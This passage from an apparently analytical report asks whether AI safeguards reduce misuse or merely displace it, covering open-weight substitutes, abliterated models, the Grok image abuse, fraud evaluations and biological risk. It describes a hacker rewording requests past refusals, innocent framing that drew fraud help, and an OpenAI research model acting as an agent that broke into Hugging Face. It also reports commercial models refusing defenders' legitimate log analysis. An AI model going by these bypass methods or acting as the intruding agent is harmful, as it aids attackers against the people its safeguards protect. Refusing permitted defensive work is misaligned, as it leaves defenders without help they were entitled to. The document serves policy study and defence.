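The gap's effect on misusers depends on what level of AI they need. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between the best AI at any given time and a fixed level of ability. The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, but once somebody has reached a certain level, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A person who needs only that fixed level, such as enough skill to break into a badly protected office network, only has to wait.

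An attacker who needs to beat improving defences may never catch up if his targets use the latest closed models to find and fix their flaws and his own model is always five months behind. So a persistent gap could protect a bank with good security indefinitely, but a dentist's surgery with old software for only a few months.

Hardware also limits who can run a model they have downloaded. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A wealthy criminal group could rent them, but someone at home could use the model only through a company that runs it for him and may monitor what he does. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, at 320 billion parameters, but still too large for an ordinary home computer. Most people who want a private model on their own machine therefore have to use a weaker one than the models in these tests.

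### Altered models on Hugging Face

A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but somebody has often already published a version without them. Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish open-weight models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. One common label is "abliterated", which refers to a technique that grew out of a 2024 discovery that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses.

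These ready-made versions lower *F*, the one-off effort of switching to a substitute, because misusers no longer have to remove the refusals themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, says determined criminals could remove them anyway, but handing out altered models to everyone is different.

The figure of 6,500 is a poor measure of how much harm people do with these models. Many are probably variants of the same few originals, and many must be small. Nobody has counted how many people use them for crime, and some users have ordinary reasons to want a model that never refuses, such as writing violent fiction or studying how refusals work. The number is also small compared with the more than two million public models Hugging Face hosted by 2025.

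Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. But its creator's other altered models remained, including another version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the creator's own tests. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one and left the others.

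Removing models from a popular website could still deter people who don't know where else to look, as the seizures of attack-for-hire websites seem to have done.

### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey asks what happens when an AI company withholds a model useful for both attack and defence, and divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as governments and organised gangs, can steal a model, buy access through a middleman, or train their own model on a better one's answers. Defenders include the many small organisations and volunteers who maintain software. Opportunists misuse AI only if it is easy to get.

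Each group finds an adequate substitute at its own rate. If the rate is *λ* a year and stays constant, the share of the group that has a substitute after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

and the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The third column of the table applies the formula for one year. The last column shows the rest of each group, who would have the model after a year only if the company had released it.

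| Group | Average wait | Have a substitute after a year | Would gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

Commey assumed these rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them. The tests of open-weight models suggest the real waits may be shorter. If a group's average wait were five months, about 91% of its members would have a substitute within a year. But a model's similar test score doesn't mean that a particular gang has the chips, skills and time to use it, so we can't work out the rates from these tests.

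At the baseline rates, withholding the model delays defenders more than it delays the sophisticated adversaries it is meant to stop. But releasing the model would also equip nearly all the opportunists, so the longer delay for defenders doesn't by itself justify release.

Suppose there are 10 sophisticated groups, 1,000 opportunists and 2,000 defenders. With the model, each sophisticated group does 100 units of harm a year and each opportunist does 1, while each defender prevents 1. These numbers are invented, but the shares come from the table. A year on, release would have the following effects:

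- It would equip four more sophisticated groups (3.87 to be exact), adding 387 units of harm a year.
- It would equip the 1,000 opportunists, adding 1,000 units.
- It would equip 993 more defenders, preventing 993 units.

Releasing the model would raise harm by 394 units a year, so withholding it is right even though six of the ten most dangerous groups have got around the restriction. Most of the harm prevented would have come from people who never tried very hard to get around it.

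If there were only 200 opportunists, release would add 587 units of harm and prevent 993, so withholding the model would be a mistake. Withholding it would also be a mistake if opportunists could find substitutes more easily than Commey assumes. With 1,000 opportunists, release prevents more harm than it adds once about 40% of them can get an adequate substitute within a year. Altered models that work straight after download, or cheap services that run them, could raise the share to that level even if the sophisticated groups did nothing differently.

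Commey also shows that release mainly helps adversaries if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. Even when adversaries are quicker, release can help them more than it helps defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

The model's weakest assumption, for this purpose, is that each group finds substitutes independently and at a steady rate. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, everyone with enough computing power got it on the same day, and before then perhaps hardly anyone had an equivalent. After a release like this, the order in which people benefit depends less on who finds the weights first than on who can use them. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out events that affect every group at once.

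### Defenders turned away

Safeguards can delay defenders, as they did after a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI agent had got into part of the company's systems, and staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 records of its actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked their requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

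OpenAI later identified the main attacker as one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so the attacker was much less restricted than the defenders' models. Commey points out that Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, and nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the defenders. The vetted programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer are meant to cover this kind of work, but an organisation in the middle of an attack may not be able to wait even two days for approval. Hugging Face recommended that companies keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model of their own ready for emergencies.

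Governments can delay defenders too. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide. Reports differ on the order's scope, but if SecureWorld's account is right, the defenders Anthropic had vetted lost access along with everyone else. Four days after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a weaker model that the order could not restrict.

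Withholding a model does not limit an adversary who already has an equivalent one. Restriction is then justified only if the harm it prevents other people from doing outweighs what defenders lose. This argument against restriction is strongest when the adversary is a government with a large AI industry of its own and weakest when the adversary is an amateur.

### How much is a head start worth?

An AI company doesn't have to choose between giving a model to everyone and to nobody. It can let selected defenders use the model first and release it later. Commey points out that such a head start is useful only if defenders have their protection working before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders put protection in place at rate *μ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance that a given defender succeeds is

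*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *λ* is now the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline sets *μ* at 2.5, so a defender needs just under five months on average. That number is assumed too.

With these values, a head start of two weeks, like the one Z.ai gave its partners, would succeed about 9% of the time. Five months, roughly the lead that Mythos 5 had over Kimi K3.1 Pro, would succeed 55% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because some adversaries would find another route first. If defenders were slower, needing two years on average while adversaries needed three months, a year's head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

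Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it, so the figure doesn't measure how many defenders were safer by the time GLM-5.3 arrived.

A fix can help attackers for a while by showing them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested this on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish the code for a fix before most users receive it in an update. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. That is a trivial expense for a gang with thousands of potential victims, though it is a lot for a bored teenager.

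Lee's result makes it more important to deliver fixes quickly. If open-weight models can exploit a flaw as soon as the fix is public, developers gain little from a head start unless they can also shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users.

### Restriction or resilience?

The case for restriction is that it delays misuse and keeps casual misusers away from the best tools. AISI describes the gap as a period in which defenders can prepare, and Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic limited Mythos Preview for that reason. On this view, even a temporary safeguard can be worthwhile, because delaying an attack by five months prevents it if the target is patched in the fourth.

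Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that efforts to keep dangerous models away from criminals will fail, and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. His main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa with little skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to be testing security with permission. He met only ten objections in more than 1,000 sessions, and got past each one by rewording his request. Uren argues that an open-weight model small enough to run at home could now do the same work for him.

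The example shows that refusals failed against one man, who was discovered because he succeeded and was careless. It is weaker evidence about external safeguards. Uren argues that nobody can distinguish a criminal from a legitimate tester by the request alone, since the difference lies in who is asking and why. That is a good argument against relying on refusals, but it supports identity checks and access tiers, which are meant to establish those facts.

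Uren wrote in June that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. By November an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The open-weight model probably can't run on a desktop computer yet, but his forecast looks more plausible than it did in June.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, takes a position between the two. She agrees that terrorists and criminals could eventually do great harm with AI, but argues that keeping a given level of ability from them indefinitely would require ever more intrusive controls as it became cheaper to reproduce. She would use the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, that could mean helping power companies and hospitals improve their systems, building the best models into defensive software, and planning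 how to recover from a large attack.

She supports some restriction, favouring modest delays that lengthen the buffer, including keeping the newest models private. She admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models could displace risk instead of reducing it. People who lose access to supervised tools may turn to unsupervised ones, foreign providers or smuggled hardware. Gomes also worries that countries that can't train their own models would become more dependent on a few foreign companies.

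Gomes's evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions failed. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, but we can't tell from this how many more chips would have crossed the border without the controls. In a survey of 302 security managers, 69% knew or suspected that their staff were using banned AI tools. Most of those employees presumably wanted to finish their work faster, so we can learn little about criminals from them. The availability of supervised alternatives also matters, and Gomes expects restriction to push fewer people into unmonitored use when they can turn to monitored services at a subsidised price.

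Much of the disagreement comes from confusing safeguards on a company's own model with restrictions on what others may publish. Toner's and Gomes's strongest objections apply to governments that try to keep open-weight models from spreading, which would mean controlling what people may download and run. Those objections apply much less to rate limits, bans and access tiers, which a company can place on its own model without restricting anyone else's, and can withdraw when they no longer serve a purpose.

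Some opponents of restriction also propose restrictions. Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards fail against people who control open-weight models, so defenders should build AI agents capable of attacks to learn what to expect. But they would confine those agents to monitored test networks and share only defensive tools with others, which is an access control.

Commey's comparison of release policies also doesn't clearly favor either side. At the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start before public release, narrowly ahead of immediate release with default safeguards. Keeping the model closed permanently comes third, and immediate release with few safeguards comes last. But when Commey varied thirteen of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations, each policy came first in some of them. Keeping the model closed permanently was best in 18% of all combinations.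 It was best in 2.5% of the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38% of the quarter with the most. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't the odds that a policy is right, but they indicate that the amount of opportunistic misuse matters at least as much as whether determined attackers can escape.

Companies' commercial interests make their arguments harder to judge. Restriction protects a closed developer's subscription income whether or not it protects anyone from hackers, and an open release can win customers from rivals while misuse harms other people. Z.ai took the danger seriously enough to limit access for two weeks, and then released the model anyway. This may have been a sincere compromise, though *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both sides of the debate could find support in it.

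Events in the autumn haven't settled the question. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious flaws disclosed in October, which some people took as the moment when AI's dangers to computer security became real. Security teams were under strain, but Lambert thinks this may be what a working system looks like while people rush to fix old software. A surge in disclosed flaws could mean that attackers are winning or that defenders are finding the flaws first. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws criminals exploited before users received the fixes, and which models the criminals used.

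## For which kinds of misuse do external safeguards reduce harm most?

External safeguards probably reduce harm most when the harm comes largely from people who misuse a tool because it is free and easily available. This was true of sexual images made without consent in early 2026, when the social network X restricted its chatbot, Grok. Safeguards seem to do less against fraud, because fraudsters have a lasting motive and good substitutes. Biological weapons are the hardest case to judge, because so few people would seriously try to make one that a safeguard could stop almost every attempt and still leave most of the risk.

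### Grok and sexual images

In December 2025, xAI let X's users edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Anyone could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that abusers used to have to find a tool, upload a photo, make the image in private and post it somewhere, and Grok reduced those four steps to one.

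Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports one researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or 160,000 in total, on one day in early January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives two estimates for longer periods. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million, including images of men and children. Not all of these were abuse, since some adult performers asked Grok to undress their own pictures.

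On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The feature had been free with a daily limit, and it stayed free in the separate Grok app (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). The daily limit had done little good because so many people were making a few images each. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). The subscription requirement was an external safeguard, while the later restriction may have combined filters with changes to the model.

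Sexualised images became much rarer on X. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images Grok made between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. A follow-up by the same research group, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January. Requests fell too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's appearance between November and 1 April. Users wrote most of them between late December and 11 January, but only about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

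The 14 January measure is unlikely to have caused the whole fall, because most of the requests came before it and AI Forensics took its second sample on the day of the announcement and the day before. The subscription requirement is a more likely cause, as are any changes X made before announcing them. Requests may also have fallen because people lost interest, as Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* predicted.

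The February requests are stronger evidence that safeguards mattered. Thousands of people were still making them, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them.

Grok was still making some sexualised images of real people. Fontana and colleagues collected a sample of public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and analysed 50,041 in which it had made an image. In 1,526 of them, or about 3%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made it. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 53%, which included anyone wearing very little, real or not. The most common requests were for more revealing clothes, often through small changes, such as opening a few buttons, that a filter for explicit words would miss.

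Those 1,526 conversations involved 839 users, but 170 users accounted for 56% of the conversations, and the nine most active for 20%. X had already restricted image generation to subscribers, so these users were presumably paying. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether heavy users had always made up such a large share. But this concentration is what we would expect if the restrictions had deterred casual users and left the committed ones.

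### Did Grok's users go elsewhere?

The closest substitutes for Grok on X were Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics found that these could still make images far more explicit than those Grok had made on X, including full nudity. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that in one mid-January analysis, an overwhelming majority of the user-made content showed nudity or sexual activity. Nobody has shown how many of the people making these images had come from X.

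Specialist "nudify" services were another option. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites that could make sexualised images from a photo of a real person. The sites averaged more than 40 million visitors a month in total between December and March, though anyone who used several sites would be counted once for each. That average covers the weeks before and after X's restrictions, so it can't show whether Grok's users moved to these sites.

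Comparing the Institute's traffic figure with Indicator's older one would be misleading, because the Institute chose its sites differently and included general tools for swapping faces and editing pictures. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The Institute's top ten had 161 million visits in the three months from December, or about 54 million a month, roughly five times as many.

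Links from X brought about 1.3 million visits to the Institute's top ten sites in those three months, less than 1% of their traffic. This is weak evidence against a mass move, because people who had heard of a site could also search for it or type in its address.

Most casual users probably didn't move to specialist sites. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* notes that Grok, unlike the usual services, was free and available to millions of people already on X. Specialist sites typically give away between one and five images, then charge as little as $1 each. That price won't stop someone obsessed with a former girlfriend, but the extra steps might deter a person who joined in because everyone else was doing it. He would have to find a site, upload the photo, perhaps pay, and then post the result himself.

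The substitute was also worse for people who wanted to humiliate someone in public, because Grok had put the image directly under the victim's own post. The Institute found that this motive was common. Someone who wanted a private picture of a colleague lost much less, since a specialist site would serve him just as well.

Committed users are harder to deter. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sharing them, closed. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used activity in the non-deepfake pornographic sections of three other sites to predict how many posts each site's deepfake section would have had without these events. One site had 737 more posts a week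 than predicted, another had 103 more, and a 4chan board where most threads ask for fake images had about 3,300 more.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of shrinking, but displacement can't explain all of the increase. MrDeepfakes had received about 49,000 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week, so it probably had too few posters to produce such a rise elsewhere. The increase on the first site also began in March, before either event. The study gives good evidence that the law and the closure did not suppress the activity, but weaker evidence of how much of it they moved elsewhere.

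Some members of these communities deliberately continue. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes forum users who know that the Act applies to platforms and people who share images, but not to people who request them or teach others to make them. The services can also persist. CIR's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* explains that the operators of undressing bots on the messaging service Telegram often keep their audience, payments and backups elsewhere, so they can replace a bot that Telegram removes.

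X's restrictions therefore probably prevented a large share of the public abuse without moving most of it elsewhere, though the most committed users still had several ways to continue. The restrictions deserve only limited credit, because xAI had made much of that abuse possible a few weeks earlier.

### What uncensored models offer a fraudster

Fraud attracts people who expect to make money from it repeatedly. In Britain, romance fraud costs victims £106 million a year, and businesses lose more than £10,000 on average when a fraudster poses as their chief executive, according to figures cited in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026).

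Mai and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested how much 14 language models would help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. They split each crime into six stages, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims, and asked two questions about each stage. One version of the questions stated the criminal purpose, and the other hid it behind an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security. They ran 20,088 evaluations in all, varying the criminal's skill and trying some simple jailbreaks.

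Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave each reply two scores from 1 to 6. The first measured whether the reply contained material a criminal could use. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, and material ready for immediate use 4. The second measured how much better the information was than a basic web search, which scored 2.

Most replies were of little use, with 88.5% scoring 2 or lower on the first measure and 67.5% on the second. Only 5.6% of replies contained ready-to-use material, but the figure was 22.5% for the two open-weight models that had been retrained to remove their refusals.

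The table shows estimated average scores for some of the models when the questions sounded innocent.

| Model | Usable material | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2.08 | 2.66 |
| Mistral Medium | Not given | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 3.26 | 2.85 |

The uncensored Llama model is small enough to run on an ordinary home computer, and was far less capable than the leading models even at the time of the tests. It still gave more usable material than Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it complied with the requests. A fraudster who needs that kind of help could be better off after a ban if it leads him to download a model like this. In that case, *r* in the earlier formula for net harm would be above 1. The scores don't show whether the messages would have fooled more victims, though, so this is only a possibility.

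Some fraudsters wouldn't need to download anything, since Mistral Medium gave the best information with its safeguards still in place. Innocent wording raised the average score by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 for information, while the simple jailbreaks made almost no difference. A company that monitors accounts might notice that twelve harmless-looking questions add up to a fraud, but Mai and colleagues scored only the replies, so their results don't show how often a company would catch this and close the account.

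The tests also didn't include determined attempts to break the safeguards, or compare the models' help with what people could find online themselves. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may offer more help. Mai and colleagues tested only text, although much reported AI-related fraud involves fake images and video. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes plans to test images, sound and AI agents. Safeguards might matter more for these if the tools fraudsters can run on their own computers are clearly worse than the ones safeguards stop them using.

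### Did ChatGPT increase cybercrime?

If AI had greatly increased fraud, restricting AI might prevent a lot of it. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) looked for such an increase in two public databases: AbuseIPDB, which collects reports linking internet addresses to hacking, spam and similar activity, and Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. The data ran until October 2023, almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

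They used a method called interrupted time series analysis, which fits this equation to the weekly number of reports:

reports = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × week + *β*₂ × after + *β*₃ × weeks since release

Here "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The first two terms describe the existing trend, *β*₂ is the jump at the release, and *β*₃ is any change in the trend from then on.

Weekly reports jumped in both databases. Reports to AbuseIPDB rose by 1.12 million, about 24% above the 4.6 million that the earlier trend implied, and reports of cryptocurrency scams rose by 722, or about 76%. Scam reports also seemed to grow faster after the jump, but this change was no longer statistically significant once Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and for how closely each week's figure tends to resemble the last. The jump in scam reports remained significant, although it could plausibly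 have been as small as 58 a week or as large as 1,342.

These results support only a weak causal claim, and Luu and Samuel themselves advise caution about causes. Their method cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time, and they had no comparison group that ChatGPT could not have affected. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed in the month ChatGPT was released, which could have led to more scams or made people more likely to report them. The number of reports also depends on how many people use each database. The suddenness of the jump also raises doubt, since criminals would need time to learn a new tool, though a rise spread over several months could look like a jump in this model.

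Even a firm causal result would reveal little about safeguards, because it would compare a world with ChatGPT to one without it, whereas a banned fraudster can still use many other models. The forum research described earlier also found little sign that AI had transformed hacking in those years.

External safeguards on a single company's model therefore probably reduce text-based fraud only slightly, though they can make large operations more expensive and provide evidence for the police. Much of the protection has to come from measures that work whichever model the fraudster used. For example, a bank that holds a suspicious transfer for a day may save the victim's money even if the scammer wrote his messages with an uncensored model.

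### Biological weapons and the few who matter

A safeguard that stops half of all scams prevents roughly half of the harm from fraud, provided the scams are of similar size. Biological weapons are different because a single success could kill a great many people. A safeguard against them has to lower the chance that anyone succeeds, and that chance may depend almost entirely on a few people.

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with such a weapon (the numbers here are invented). Of these, 990 are curious, angry or showing off, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The other ten are determined and have some relevant skill, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The total risk is about 1.1% a year, with 1% from the ten and 0.1% from everyone else.

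| What the safeguard does | Fall in the number of people trying | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deters all 990 casual users | 99% | 9% |
| Stops five of the ten determined users | 0.5% | 45% |
| Halves the chances of all ten without stopping them | 0% | 45% |

A company that judged safeguards by counting attempts would rate the first one highly and see no benefit from the third. The first is still worth having, because if a disaster would kill 100,000 people, cutting its annual risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 100 lives a year on average.

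How much a model raises these chances is uncertain. Researchers can give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. But such a trial measures the average effect on volunteers who mean no harm and take part for a few weeks, while a determined attacker might persist for years.

Small trials also can't easily rule out rare successes. If 150 novices used a model and none completed the work, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, 20 out of 1,000 people who tried equally hard would succeed.

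According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. This is weaker than a finding that the models did help, but it was still a sensible reason to act, given how much harm a mistake could do.

The safeguards include filters and vetting of research institutions. Filters suit this danger better than rate limits or bans do, because a misuser might need only a few good answers, and closing his account afterwards would not take them back. Filters can also be strict without hindering honest users much. A filter as hard to defeat as the one Anthropic tested could frustrate a determined novice as well as a casual one, but it would do little to stop a government laboratory that already employs experts.

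A novice blocked by a closed model may switch to an open-weight one if a good enough one exists. Testers found that closed models led by a few months on hacking tasks, but their lead in biology may be quite different. If an open-weight model matched the closed ones on the relevant knowledge, the closed models' filters would stop few people except those too impatient to switch. Developers may delay this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight models.

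A weapon also needs physical materials, which nobody can download. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* notes that a toxin design is dangerous only if somebody can produce and distribute the toxin. Governments have long relied on this need for materials, and many export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict ingredients rather than information.

Screening DNA orders applies the same idea to biology. Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got his instructions from a filtered model, an uncensored one or a textbook, so switching models doesn't help him. But he may be able to avoid screening if he can find a supplier that doesn't do it.

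Combining the two controls could let far fewer attackers through than either alone. If a filter stopped 80% of determined attackers and screening stopped 80% of the rest, only 4% would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone clever enough to defeat the filter is also more likely to defeat the screening.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* argues that restricting what AI can do is justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and the restrictions can be targeted. Biological weapons meet these conditions better than text-based fraud does, so safeguards against them are easier to justify. However, biological attacks are too rare for anyone to show how much risk these safeguards have removed.

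### The three cases compared

The last column of the table is a judgement about safeguards on one company's model, while substitutes remain available elsewhere.

| | Strength of motive | Nearness of substitute | Harm per success | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images on X | Weak for many, strong for a few | Near for private images, less so for public humiliation | Severe for the person shown | Large reduction, though committed users carry on |
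| Text-based fraud | Strong and lasting | Very near | Money, sometimes a victim's savings | Small reduction, with much displacement |
| Biological weapons | Very strong in a very few people | Uncertain, and nearer as open-weight models improve | Possibly many thousands of deaths | Far fewer attempts, with a smaller and uncertain fall in risk |

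## How could anyone tell displacement from reduction?

An AI company that bans 1,000 scammers can't tell from its records whether they quit scamming or moved to another model. If misuse of its model falls by 80%, total harm may have fallen by just as much or not at all.

More detailed records wouldn't help, because the missing information concerns what people do elsewhere. Researchers could look for it in four ways.

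| Measure | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a safeguard in stages | Start dates, and harm before and after each one | The AI company; police and banks |
| Matching banned accounts | Payment details, phone numbers, devices, dates and amounts of use | Each AI company separately |
| Tracking forums and prices | Posts and adverts over several years | University archives, security companies |
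| Counting victims | Reported cases and losses | Police, banks, online platforms |

### Introducing a safeguard in stages

If a company starts checking identities in one country in January and in another in July, researchers can compare the two countries in the months between. Anything that affects both equally, such as a new kind of scam, doesn't change the difference between them. The company could choose the order at random, as Bogotá did with its street segments.

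Scammers and their victims often live in different countries. An identity check in Cambodia might reduce fraud in Canada, so researchers would have to trace the harm back to the country where the scammer opened his account.

Misusers can also get around regional limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market that sells discounted access to leading models wherever the buyer lives. If blocked misusers buy accounts from the country without the check, that country is no longer a fair comparison. Suppose accounts in each country do 100 units of harm a month. After the check, harm falls to 60 in the first country, but half of the missing 40 units reappear in the second, raising its harm to 120. Comparing the two countries would suggest that the check prevented 60 units of harm, when it actually prevented 20.

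A company could also introduce a safeguard in one product at a time, restricting its chat app before the service it sells to programmers. It could then check whether blocked users move to the other product, which is the only kind of displacement it can measure by itself. xAI, for instance, may have been able to count how many of the people it blocked on X went on to make sexual images in the separate Grok app.

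If a safeguard takes effect everywhere at once, researchers could borrow the method of the OxyContin study, which compared states where misuse of the drug had been common with states where it had been rare. They would compare frauds that had relied heavily on the company's model with frauds that hadn't, but the company would first have to say which ones had.

Staging leaves some people exposed for longer. That is easier to defend for a new daily limit than for a filter against biological weapons.

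### Matching banned accounts

AI companies could check whether the people they ban turn up at other companies. An independent body could compare card numbers, phone numbers and devices in coded form and publish only the totals. Companies then wouldn't see each other's lists, and a user banned by mistake at one company wouldn't lose accounts at the others.

The totals could overstate or understate displacement. Suppose one company bans 1,000 people, and a month later 200 of them have accounts with a rival. If 150 already had those accounts before the ban, only 50 are new. If 30 of 1,000 similar users who were never banned also joined the rival that month, the ban explains only about 20 of the 50, so it seems to have displaced 2% of those banned, not 20%. However, the 150 may have shifted their work to their existing accounts, so the matching body would need to know how much people used their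 accounts as well as when they opened them.

The true figure could also be much higher, because people who intend to carry on have good reason to change their cards and phones. After dark-web drug markets closed, researchers who followed Bitcoin wallets found far more people trading elsewhere than researchers who followed usernames did. Matching cards and phones would also miss people who switched to a stolen account, which would match its owner, or to a downloaded model, which would leave no account to match. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored language models, so an agreement among a few large companies would cover only some of the places someone misusing AI could go.

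### Forum talk and illicit prices

The Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums is the best public record of what misusers say to each other, though it isn't fully public. Academics can use it if their institution signs a licence agreement with the university.

Counting posts is a poor way to detect displacement, partly because the numbers are small. Hughes and colleagues found that none of the AI topics they tracked had more than 100 threads in a month, and threads mentioning WormGPT never reached 25. A fall from 24 threads to 18 could easily be chance. Counts by topic also leave out many threads, because the researchers' topic model failed to assign 43.7% of threads to any topic when tested on six boards about AI. Forum users may also have moved to Discord or Telegram, and a researcher who watched only the forums could mistake that move for a loss of interest in crime.

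Prices may be more useful. Hughes and colleagues proposed the price of fake nude images as an indicator. Few people would pay for these images if any free chatbot would make them, but sellers can charge more if safeguards mean that making them takes more skill or effort. In 2023, one seller asked $1 for a single picture or $75 for 90.

In 2026 specialist websites were still charging as little as $1. That doesn't show that safeguards achieved nothing in between, because cheaper computing may have offset any price increase they caused. A website and a forum seller may also offer quite different products.

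As with account prices, a price rise could reflect either scarcer supply or greater demand. If the extra demand comes from customers blocked elsewhere, it is displacement. If sales rise along with prices, displaced demand is the more likely explanation, while falling sales would suggest scarcity. Sellers rarely publish sales figures, but researchers could estimate some sales from Bitcoin payments.

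Many buyers of illicit or uncensored AI services don't use them to harm anyone. *Real Money, Fake Models* attributes part of the demand for resold access to researchers in places such as China, where they can't buy official access, and to students and others who can't afford the official price. Muah.AI, an uncensored service in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, charges many of its users $19.99 a month, but that price probably depends more on customers who want erotic role-play than on fraudsters. The same study found only 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, too few to establish a trend.

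AI companies could distort prices too. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them. An outside researcher might then credit the filters for high prices that the developer's own purchases caused.

### Counting victims

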